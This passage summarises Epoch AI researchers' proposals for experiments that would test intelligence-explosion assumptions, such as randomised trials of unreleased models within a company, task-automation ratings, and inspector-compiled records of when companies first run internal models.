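Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. They ask how much a huge number of AI researchers would speed up progress. An experiment on leads would have to measure how much better a company does with the newest AI than with the AI its competitors have.

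A company could test how much a lead helps it get further ahead. It could give half of its research teams, chosen at random, its newest unreleased model, and give the other half the best model available to outsiders. With equal computing power, the difference in what the teams achieved would be a fair estimate of the effect. If the two halves did about equally well, $r$ would be close to zero, however much of the work AI was doing. Comparing teams that use AI with teams that don't wouldn't measure this effect, since every serious competitor uses AI.

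Epoch AI has started to describe the work by listing more than sixty tasks in AI research and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. If several companies reported on the same list, outsiders could see whether one was automating tasks that the others could not. They would still need to know whether the automation made that company's next model arrive sooner.

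Estimating $c$ would require a record of when each company first had a model of a given ability running internally, even if it never released the model. Inspectors with access to the companies could compile this record using a common set of private tests. If Hanson is right, the delay between the leader and the next company will stay short, and will shrink as progress speeds up. If one company were running away, the delay would grow from one model to the next, or hold steady while capability doubled faster and faster. Companies would have to report unreleased models promptly, because if the reports came a year late, one company might already have won.
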